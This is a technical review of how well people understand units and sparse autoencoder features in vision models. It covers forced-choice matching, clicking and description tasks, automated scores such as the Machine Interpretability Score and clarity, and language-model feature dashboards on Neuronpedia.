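Elimination involves some knowledge of the unit. Someone who knows that corn barely activates a unit can make correct predictions about pictures of corn. But researchers usually look at top images to learn what a unit detects, and a participant can get these trials right without knowing what the unit detects.

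### Correcting for the baseline

In the original task, people were right 83% of the time on ResNet-50 and 80% on the ViT. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores. ResNet-50 is then 23 points above its baseline and the ViT is 27 points above its own (26 with the unrounded baseline), so the ViT now ranks higher.

Subtraction ignores how much room each baseline leaves for improvement. From 60%, accuracy can rise by at most 40 points, and from 53.6% by 46.4. One can instead divide the gain by the room available:

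k = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.57 for ResNet-50 and 0.264 / 0.464 = 0.57 for the ViT. On this measure, the maximal images removed the same share of the remaining errors in both networks.

Another correction comes from signal detection theory. If the maximal and minimal images supply independent evidence and people combine it optimally, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of the two separate d′ values. The contribution of the maximal images is then √(d′² − d′₀²), where d′ comes from the original accuracy and d′₀ from the baseline.

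| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Subtract the baseline | 23 points | 26 points | ViT |
| Divide by the room left | 57% | 57% | Neither |
| Combine independent evidence (d′) | 1.30 | 1.18 | ResNet-50 |

The choice depends on how people combine the two kinds of evidence, which nobody has measured, so the control doesn't show that the ViT is easier to interpret. But it does show that a three-point lead means little when the baselines differ by six points. Zimmermann and colleagues had set 10 points as the smallest difference between networks that would matter in practice.

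The main result, that no network was much easier than the rest, is less sensitive to the baseline. A network with 80% accuracy would score 50% on the third measure if its baseline were 60%, and 57% if its baseline were 53.6%. Baselines in this range could change the order of the networks but would probably not hide a large benefit of scale. But the baselines of the other seven networks are unknown.

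Testing only neurons can also hide differences between models. In their study of neurons and learned directions, Colin and colleagues also tested VGG16, an older convolutional network. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but the difference showed only when people judged learned directions.

### Comparisons between displays

Comparisons between displays are safer because the units and queries stay the same, but the minimal references usually change with the display. When Borowski and colleagues showed synthetic images, the minimal references were synthetic too. Rejecting a photograph of corn is presumably easier after seeing nine photographs of corn than after nine distorted patterns. So some of the advantage of photographs may come from easier elimination.

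Photographs also did better than feature visualizations when participants saw only maximal images, so the minimal images can't explain all of their advantage. The finding that photographs are the better display for the matching task still stands, though the minimal images may account for part of their advantage in the full display.

### Clicking where a feature fires

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues compare models by replacing the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to reject. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing explanation methods, and little into finding out how well people can understand the models themselves.

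The new tasks use features from sparse autoencoders. The forced choice would work poorly for these features, because a sparse feature is inactive on most images and so has no distinctive set of minimally activating images.

In the localizability task, the participant studies an explanation of a feature and then clicks where the feature should fire in a new photograph. The explanation consists of a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and records the feature's response each time. A region is hot if the response tends to be strong when that region is visible.

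The score compares the click with a smoothed RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and p_μ the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average value. Then:

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels in a heatmap with one hot area are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click on a pixel at the 35th percentile scores 0.25, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5.

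Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but a person clicking at random on this heatmap would have an expected score of 0.40. A random click has a 70% chance of landing below the heatmap's average, where the mean score is 0.25, and a 30% chance of landing above it, where the mean score is 0.75. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks score 0.5 in expectation, which is true only for heatmaps whose average equals their median, and they dropped the claim in the later version.

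The guessing level therefore still varies between features, although the score was meant to remove this variation. It tends to be lower for features with one small hot area, because most of the pixels in their heatmaps are below the average. This puts models with such features at a slight disadvantage, so the variation can't explain why they did better.

### Choosing the features

Earlier studies mostly sampled units at random. Colin and colleagues instead took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model. They excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches. Some features were selected for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for a supervised vision transformer.

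The nearly 5,900 features far outnumber the 767 units in the earlier comparison, but each feature received very few answers. In a pilot with 80 units, Colin and colleagues had found that testing more units stabilized a model's average faster than testing each unit more often. The results are therefore much more informative about models than about individual features.

In each model, all the features come from the last layer that represents the image. The sparse autoencoders used to find them are only moderately stable. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the same model from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new one. Restricting the analysis to these stable features changed a model's localizability score by at most 3.3 points, so unstable features don't explain the results.

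Colin and colleagues also assume that each autoencoder feature represents a single concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cautions that an autoencoder can have many features, nearly perpendicular directions and few active features per input, with no guarantee that any of its directions corresponds to a concept people would recognize.

### Describing a feature in words

In the semanticity task, participants see the same display but write a one-sentence description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers compute two scores from the descriptions:

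- Plausibility is how well the description matches the feature's top photographs. A program crops each of the nine photographs around its hottest point, and a CLIP model compares the crops with the text. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features averaged 0.19.
- Agreement is how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature are, according to a model that compares sentences.

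The crops reward precision. With crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored higher than "stingray" for one feature, whereas with whole photographs the two descriptions tied.

One of the six tested models is itself a CLIP model, which could bias the plausibility scores, so the researchers rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. Among the five larger tested models, the supervised one always came first and SigLIP last. CLIP was the best of the foundation models (large models pretrained for general use) with most scorers, but second worst overall with BLIP.

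Neither score tests whether participants can predict if a feature will respond to a new image. Participants describe nine photographs, and a program checks the description against those same photographs. A description can be plausible, and popular with other participants, even if it fails on new images. Localizability uses a new photograph, but participants know that the feature responds somewhere in it, so they only have to predict where.

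### Six vision transformers

About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the checks on practice, attention and completion time. They gave about 13,400 responses. Colin, Oliver and Serre's conference abstract on the clicking task, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, reports that 228 of the participants did it.

The two supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The table gives each model's median localizability, plausibility and agreement, and its average confidence.

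| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did significantly better than all four foundation models, but the smaller supervised model, ViT-S, was less than a point ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP in localizability. On a heatmap like the one in the example, a score of 86 corresponds to clicking a pixel hotter than 92% of the others, and a score of 71 to clicking one hotter than 83%. So people can roughly locate even DINOv2's features.

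Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest localizability and agreement. Across the study, confidence was only weakly correlated with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Average confidence for each of the six models was between 3.38 and 3.68 on a five-point scale, so the differences were small. But if participants could tell when they had misunderstood a feature, they should have been less confident about DINOv2 than about the other models. This supports Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that feeling you understand something is poor evidence that you do.

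The comparison may favor the supervised models because it uses the features that matter most for sorting photographs into ImageNet categories, and supervised models learn by sorting photographs into categories. Foundation models serve many other purposes, and the features important for those might have been easier or harder to interpret.

### Heatmaps as the correct answer

A RISE heatmap estimates which regions matter, so some correct clicks may be scored as wrong. To test how much this affects the results, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. They conclude that the broad order of the models stayed the same, but the details changed considerably.

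| Model | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

ViT-B is still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = .11). People probably locate the features of DINOv2 and SigLIP less well than those of ViT-B. The gap between ViT-B and the other two foundation models, DINOv3 and CLIP, may depend on the type of heatmap.

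Participants had studied RISE heatmaps in the explanation, which may be one reason that their clicks agreed better with RISE than with HSIC.

### Where people would click without an explanation

Colin and colleagues argue that participants must rely on understanding the feature, because there is no wrong option to eliminate. But participants can also click on whatever is most prominent in the photograph, a shortcut that beat chance in the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues.

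The shortcut could be even more effective here. The features contributed most to classifying particular photographs, and those photographs apparently served as the queries. If a model classifies a photograph as a mud turtle, the features that contributed most are likely to respond to some part of the turtle. The instructions warned participants that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object, but for someone with no better idea, clicking on the turtle would still be a good guess.

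The effect could also differ between models, a problem the control exposed in the matching task. If a model's important features nearly always lie on the main object, people would score high even if they ignored the explanation. Researchers could measure this by showing some participants the photographs with no explanation, or with the explanation of an unrelated feature. Colin and colleagues report no such control for the clicking task.

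Another of their results counts slightly against this objection. They measured how much each model relies on the image regions that people attend to, and found almost no correlation with localizability (0.14). The correlation would probably be stronger if people were mainly clicking on whatever caught their attention. But the measure is about whole classifications instead of single features, and six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

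The study also can't show which part of the display helps, because all participants saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Perhaps most people looked only at the heatmaps, saw that they highlighted animals' heads, and clicked on a head. In the occlusion experiment, blurring everything except the most important region of each photograph gave people similar information but didn't improve their accuracy. Removing one part of the display at a time would show whether heatmaps are more useful when the task is to point.

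### Local features and human similarity judgments

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that go with high scores. The best predictor was locality, or how far a feature's heat is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap's values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the heat is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. H is about 0.5 if the heat is spread evenly over a quarter of the image and absent elsewhere, and about 0.9 if it is spread evenly over only 1%.

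Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Colin and colleagues suggest that a concentrated response gives people something definite to look at, such as an object part or a texture, while a diffuse one makes them guess what the active regions have in common.

Part of this relationship may come from how the quantities were measured. The same type of heatmap determines the locality of a feature, the score for a click and the position of the crops for plausibility. Agreement is the only measure scored without heatmaps, although participants did see them. A concentrated heatmap also makes the display clearer, since it shows people exactly where to look. In the earlier matching task, which had no heatmaps, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how localized a unit's response was and how well people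 did.

The other predictor was a model's agreement with people's broad similarity judgments. In the THINGS dataset, people saw three images of different objects and picked the odd one out. The more often a model made the same choice, the better people did on its features, with correlations of about 0.85 for all three interpretability scores. On a second dataset of broad judgments, the correlations were lower (0.6 to 0.71) and not significant. Agreement with judgments about finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, was not significantly related to the scores.

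Each of these correlations is calculated from six models. The paper reports them as rank correlations, but some of the values, including 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, are impossible for the ranks of six models without ties. The conference abstract by Colin and colleagues reports the same 0.84 for localizability and broad similarity as an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation is about 0.77, which is not significant. The researchers also tested more than 30 correlations on the same six models, so one or two would probably have reached significance by chance. The link between locality and plausibility is strong enough to hold up despite this, but the link between locality and broad similarity judgments may not be.

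Six data points are also too few to show that two things are unrelated. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of a model's performance, because none of the correlations with performance was significant. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to 0.54. That range is compatible with no relationship, but also with a strong tendency for more accurate models to be harder to interpret.

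### Tuning a model on human judgments

Changing one model and retesting it gives better evidence than correlations between six models that differ in many ways. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's fine-grained similarity judgments. They analyzed the answers of 119 participants.

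| Model | Localizability | Match with fine-grained human judgments | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2, tuned | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

The tuned model did significantly better than the other two, and about as well as the supervised ViT-B in the larger study. So a foundation model can have features that people can locate. DINOv3's seven-point lead over the original DINOv2 was not significant.

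This does not necessarily contradict the comparison of six models, in which fine-grained similarity judgments did not predict localizability. Those six models all matched the judgments between 83.5% and 87.8% of the time, a range that may be too narrow to reveal a relationship, and the tuned model is far outside that range.

Colin and colleagues observed that the tuning also made the features more localized and less dependent on the rest of the image, and that their synthetic images had less visual detail. The higher score may therefore come from locality rather than from the match with human judgments itself. Training DINOv2 further on some other task that makes its features local would help separate the two explanations. Colin and colleagues also think the loss of wider context may explain the seven-point drop in accuracy. If so, the features became easier to locate partly because they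 carried less information.

### Features with no particular place

People can't be expected to find where some features are active in an image. A vision transformer mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be active in one patch because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that top images mislead people about such features, even when the display marks where the feature is active.

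Their main example is a feature of a CLIP model that they label "Despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of bare floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture causes that activity. They report that the feature fires only when pills appear together with a frowning face. A person who saw only the active patches would have no reason to connect the feature with pills or frowning faces.

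Han and colleagues find the cause of an activation by tracing it back through the network to the patches that contributed to it. To check the result, they started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster in this order than when they added the most active patches first. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for those whose active patches didn't cause the activation. These were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of the features inspected in layer 22, near the end of the network. Many stood for abstract things, such as "three".

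Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a similar division without judging features by eye. They took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by a single patch, so that nearly all the patches in the two crops were identical. Some features of CLIP models stayed active on the same content, while others moved unpredictably to different patches. They then removed each group from the model and found that the stable features mainly carried local detail, while the unstable ones mainly carried information about the whole scene.

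The clicking task avoids part of this problem. RISE measures which visible regions raise a feature's response, so for "Despair" the heatmap should mark the pills and the face, not the floor. But for a feature like "three", a participant could understand the feature and still not know which of the three objects to click. A low localizability score can therefore mean that people misunderstand a feature, or that the feature depends on the whole picture.

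Descriptions test features like this better, because people can write "three" without pointing at anything. The answer might still get a low plausibility score, since a crop around the point of highest activation may show only one of the objects. Measuring agreement between participants avoids both problems, and agreement was lowest for DINOv2. So the difficulty of pointing at diffuse features is probably not the only reason for DINOv2's poor results.

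## Replacing human observers with a model of visual similarity

Zimmermann and colleagues released the IMI dataset hoping that researchers would build an automated substitute for human participants. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* introduced one, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), in which a program does the matching task using only the images' visual similarity. Its scores agree closely with people's, which makes very large surveys of units possible. This agreement also suggests that people may be able to do the task without understanding the unit.

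### From image similarity to a score

The program receives what a participant sees: nine maximal references (E⁺), nine minimal references (E⁻) and two query images. It measures similarity with DreamSim, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The developers of DreamSim fine-tuned it on people's judgments of how similar images are. The calculation has four steps:

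1. For each query q, average its similarity to the maximal references, s(q, E⁺), and to the minimal references, s(q, E⁻).
2. Subtract to find how much more the query resembles the maximal references: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Turn the difference between the strongly activating query q⁺ and the weakly activating query q⁻ into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ( (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / α ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
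4. Average p over 20 trials with different images.

The constant α sets the program's confidence for a given difference in similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 0.16, which gave scores in roughly the same range as people's on a random 5% of the IMI units. The published formula multiplies by α instead of dividing by it, but that would limit scores to at most 0.66, and the paper reports averages of 0.99.

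Here is a trial with invented similarities:

| Query | Similarity to maximal references | Similarity to minimal references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Weakly activating | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

The two values of Δ differ by 0.32. Dividing this by 0.16 gives 2, so p is σ(2), or 0.88. If the difference on another trial is 0.08, p is 0.62, and the average p over both trials is 0.75.

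The program would pick the right query on both trials, so its accuracy would be 100%. The score is lower because it also depends on how clear each choice was, which helps to tell units apart. When Klindt and colleagues tried a simpler program on the same kind of task, its accuracy was often at the maximum, so they preferred to score units by the average similarity among their top five images.

### Agreement with people's scores

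Across the IMI units, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a perfect predictor would not reach 1, because the human scores are noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated that the highest possible correlation was 0.82. The MIS therefore predicts differences between units nearly as well as the noise allows.

This depends on having a good model of similarity. With two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlation falls to about 0.50 and 0.70.

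The correlation is 0.98 for averages over whole networks, but this test is less demanding, and LPIPS does just as well on it. The comparison covers 14 conditions instead of nine because people had judged two of the networks in several settings, which evidently include the harder queries. People scored about 80% on the standard task for all nine networks, so the harder settings probably account for much of the variation. If so, the correlation mainly shows that the program, like people, does worse when the queries are less extreme.

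Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to choose units that no person had judged yet. They took the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring of these units from each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In a new experiment, 236 crowd workers did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low-scoring ones. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, with a correlation of 0.85.

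The researchers changed only which units people judged, not the units themselves, so the result is better described as a successful prediction than as a causal intervention, which is their term. It is strong evidence that the score can predict which of a network's units are easiest and hardest, but weaker evidence about the units in between, since choosing extremes tends to raise a correlation.

### A survey of 70 million units

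Scoring every unit in a model takes an average of less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, all trained at least partly on ImageNet. They estimate that the same survey with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference between averages came from the worst units. In some models, the scores formed two clusters, one only slightly above 0.5. A model with a low average may therefore have many ordinary units and a group that people could hardly predict.

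More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The nine-model study had found no visible relationship, but it could easily have missed one of this strength. The drop in score looks small in practice, however. One version of ResNet-50 is 81.2% accurate and scores 0.901, while GoogLeNet is 69.2% accurate and scores 0.908. A model with 88.1% accuracy scores 0.864. Scores across all 835 models span about 11 points, barely more than the earlier study's 10-point threshold.

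Many of the 835 models are also variants of the same few designs, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Newer designs might both be more accurate and score lower for unrelated reasons.

The survey also compared layers:

- Type: linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers and then the two main kinds of normalization layer. The differences were small.
- Position: scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth.
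- Width: layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network scored higher, perhaps because fewer of their units are polysemantic.

For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation with width was 0.94, but it comes from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hide variation within each group. Width may also vary with depth, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. They take the result as a hint that making layers wider could make a model more interpretable. Training one design at several widths would test this better.

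The researchers followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined while accuracy improved. Since this is one network, differences in design can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colors and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This explanation fits the top images of some units whose scores fell.

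They also compared neurons with autoencoder features from the same layer. In a GoogLeNet layer where the original units already averaged 0.912, autoencoders brought no clear benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer where the original units averaged 0.854, autoencoders raised the score to as much as 0.922.

These figures may underestimate the features, because sparse features have no distinctive minimal images, and comparing queries with arbitrary ones adds little except noise.

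### Matching without a hypothesis

The program has no information about the unit except the images in the trial. It compares a query with each of the nine maximal references separately and averages the results, so it doesn't identify what the references have in common. Yet it predicts how well people do on each unit almost as accurately as the data allow. A participant could therefore do well by picking the query that looks more like the maximal references, without forming any hypothesis about what the unit detects.

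"Looks like" has a broad meaning here. DreamSim builds on large vision models, so its similarity scores can probably reflect that two pictures both show dogs, even if their colors and textures differ.

The agreement does not prove that people choose by visual similarity. References that look alike should also make it easier to form a correct hypothesis about the unit, so people who reason about the unit and people who match by appearance could find the same units easy. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at individual choices. Klindt and colleagues did this with LPIPS, which matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well in later layers. Repeating the comparison with DreamSim would be more informative, and the IMI dataset already contains the necessary answers.

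The best evidence would come from trials on which the two strategies give different answers. Suppose a unit responds to eyes and its references show dogs in parks. One query is a close-up of a cat's face, and the other shows a dog from behind in a park. Matching by overall appearance favors the dog, but someone who has worked out that the unit responds to eyes will choose the cat. Trials built from the top and bottom of a unit's ranking probably contain few such conflicts.

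The occlusion experiment avoids the problem in another way, because overall visual similarity is little help in choosing between two copies of the same photograph. References helped people much less in that experiment, as one would expect if people rely on visual similarity in the matching task.

### Shortcuts built into the formula

Rearranging the difference in step 3 separates the contributions of the two sets of references:

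Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺) ] + [ s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) ]

The part with E⁺ measures how much better the correct query matches the maximal references. The part with E⁻ measures how much better the wrong query matches the minimal ones, which is the elimination shortcut. In the example above, the two parts contribute 0.27 and 0.05. A unit with contributions of 0 and 0.32 would get the same 0.88, even though its maximal references did not help.

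The MIS therefore gives elimination as much weight as recognition. Zimmermann and colleagues describe both as possible strategies in the human task. Since people can also use elimination as a shortcut, close agreement between the MIS and their answers can't show whether the MIS relies on it.

When Colin and colleagues tested people on elimination alone, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by six points, more than half the range across all 835 models in the survey. Some of the survey's differences between networks may therefore reflect how uniform each network's minimal images are. Dropping the part with E⁻, refitting α and rerunning the survey would test this without new participants.

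DreamSim also compares whole images, and the formula does not account for which part of an image activated the unit, so shared backgrounds raise the score just as shared objects do. Like most of the human scores, the standard MIS covers only extreme queries.

These weaknesses would become more serious if developers trained networks to raise the score, which Zimmermann and colleagues present as an opportunity. A network could score well if each unit's top images shared a color or a background, whatever role those units played in its decisions. The untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on color. The researchers warn that such training could produce models that score very well but remain hard for people to understand, and that someone might trust a model just because it scores high.

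For now, the score is most useful for screening. It can identify units that people will probably find hard, or help researchers choose which of several hundred models to test in a human study. It is much less suited to judging new kinds of display, such as heatmaps or written descriptions. These might help people form better hypotheses, but the score would not reflect the improvement because the program only compares whole images.

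### Clarity and polysemanticity

Other automated measures leave out the query images and score the activating examples directly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each example to the region that mattered to the neuron, which removes some of the irrelevant background. A large pretrained model then turns the n crops into vectors v₁, …, vₙ. A neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

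clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Clarity can be low because a neuron responds to two distinct things or because its examples have only a loose theme. To separate these cases, a program sorts the crops into two clusters and adds up the vectors in each, giving c₁ and c₂:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(c₁, c₂)

Suppose a neuron's 30 examples are 15 cats and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The neuron's clarity is 0.49 and its polysemanticity is 0.75. A neuron whose examples all have a similarity of 0.49 to one another has the same clarity, but a polysemanticity of only about 0.06.

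The MIS doesn't make this distinction. It also gives the cat-and-car neuron a lower score because a picture of a cat resembles only the cats among the references, which lowers the average similarity. A person might need just one matching reference, though. The program by Klindt and colleagues likewise used only the most similar reference.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 crowd workers to check their measures, with separate studies for clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between neurons. Correlations between the measures and people's judgments were above 0.74. In one task, participants saw examples of three concepts and had to find the one that did not belong, and the measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such measures can be more reliable than people, but add that crowd workers have a reason to hurry. These studies tested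 how people perceive a set of examples, not whether they can predict a neuron's response to a new image.

The results also differ from those of the MIS survey, which found lower scores in more accurate models. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more accurate, more extensively trained version of ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard version. The findings are compatible because Dreyer and colleagues measured only the layer just before the output, while the survey averaged over nearly all layers. With longer training, neurons near the output may become more specific to single classes, which makes their examples more alike.

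One of their examples shows how very similar pictures can make it hard to tell what a neuron responds to. The standard ResNet-50 had learned a mop-like texture that it used to recognize both mops and Komondors, dogs with a corded white coat. The better-trained version had a concept specific to Komondors. Pictures of one breed look more alike, but a mixture of dogs and mops makes the texture easier to identify.

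### Finding the odd one out

In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose replacing people with DreamSim or LPIPS in an odd-one-out task. The task measures how consistent a unit's top inputs look. Unlike the MIS, it doesn't require two opposite sets of references, so it should suit sparse features better.

A second version of the task compares units with one another to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. None of the scores for single units measure this, so an autoencoder with a thousand features that all respond to dogs could score perfectly on consistency and still explain very little of what the network represents.

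Issa and colleagues emphasize that their approach needs no written descriptions, so it also works for concepts that are hard to put into words. They say it adapts readily to text and biological data. They report no comparison with human answers in their conference abstract. For text, the approach would need a model of similarity that matches readers' judgments as well as DreamSim matches viewers' judgments.

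### Similar examples and predictable features

If visual consistency were a good substitute for predictability, their scores should rise and fall together. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared them on 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. It measured consistency as the activation-weighted average of image similarity. To measure predictability, it gave a language model captions of image patches along with the feature's activations. The language model proposed a concept and used it to predict the feature's activations in other images. The prediction score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

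The two scores showed no clear relationship. The combination with the most consistent images had a consistency score of 0.106 but a prediction score of only 0.16. The one with the best prediction score (0.43) had a consistency score of 0.001, among the lowest.

This doesn't show which score is closer to human understanding. Captions lose visual detail, so a feature that people could easily predict from the images might still get a low prediction score. The human check of that score covered two features and 14 images, and gave a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's performance and people's (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

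## What language-model dashboards show, and how readers have been tested on them

Few studies have tested how well readers of language-model dashboards understand the features shown. Most measured whether the displayed passages seem to belong together, not whether readers can predict the feature's response to new text.

### The parts of a feature page

The usual dashboard layout comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a small one-layer language model and published a page for every feature. The website Neuronpedia hosts such pages for many models, and most of these pages follow the same layout, according to its guide *SAE Features*.

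One of the original features responds to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues studied it closely because a program can easily check whether a character is Arabic. Its page has these parts:

- Activating texts: short passages with color on the tokens (words or pieces of words) where the feature is active. The strongest are in languages that use Arabic script.
- Weaker examples: passages from several levels between the maximum activation and zero.
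- A histogram of how many tokens activate the feature at each strength. A related figure, the density, is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active at all.
- Promoted and suppressed tokens: those that the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next output. This feature promotes Arabic characters and fragments of them.
- The effect of removal: underlines on tokens that the model predicts better or worse when the feature is set to zero. Removing this feature made predictions of Arabic tokens worse.

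Neuronpedia adds a label written by a language model and a box where readers can test their own text. Some pages also have a "Steer" control, which lets readers change the feature's strength while the model generates text.

The colored tokens alone may not be enough to identify a feature. In one of Bricken and colleagues' larger autoencoders, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. A reader has to work out from the surrounding words that one of them responds to "the" in mathematical prose.

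Each page is also based on a limited sample of text. One Neuronpedia page describes a feature of Google's Gemma 2 model that seems to respond to the word "dashboard". The page uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens, from a single collection of text. The feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.003%. If that figure comes from the same sample, the feature was active on only about 90 tokens.

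### From the strongest activations to the weakest

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active. Even a weak activation is informative, since Arabic is then nearly 200 times as common as in the data overall. But a reader who had seen only the top passages would expect Arabic every time and be wrong about three quarters of the weakest activations.

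Bricken and colleagues take their weaker examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, which only partly corrects this impression. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and 900 of these activations are below a tenth of the maximum. Ten evenly spaced intervals put those 900 into one group and spread the other 100 over the remaining nine. If the activations were instead sorted by strength into ten groups of 100, nine of the groups would contain only weak activations.

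*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of later work by Anthropic, which also published the original pages, objects to the even spacing. Anthropic describes one feature of its model Claude 3 Sonnet as sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the critique, the median text that activates this feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own automated ratings.

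Strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones, which is a reason to name features after their top texts. If you add up the strengths of the Arabic feature's activations, most of the total comes from Arabic text. A name based on the top texts can therefore describe most of a feature's influence and still be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

### Promoted tokens and automatic labels

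The list of promoted tokens does not depend on the activating texts. As Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe it, a program computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = N(d) · W

Here d is the feature's direction, N is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The promoted tokens are those with the highest scores.

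For the "dashboard" feature, the top ten promoted tokens are all forms such as "Dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH", with scores from 2.17 down to 1.12. The suppressed tokens, which include "wine" and "EconPapers", have no obvious theme, and their scores are weak (−0.28 to −0.36).

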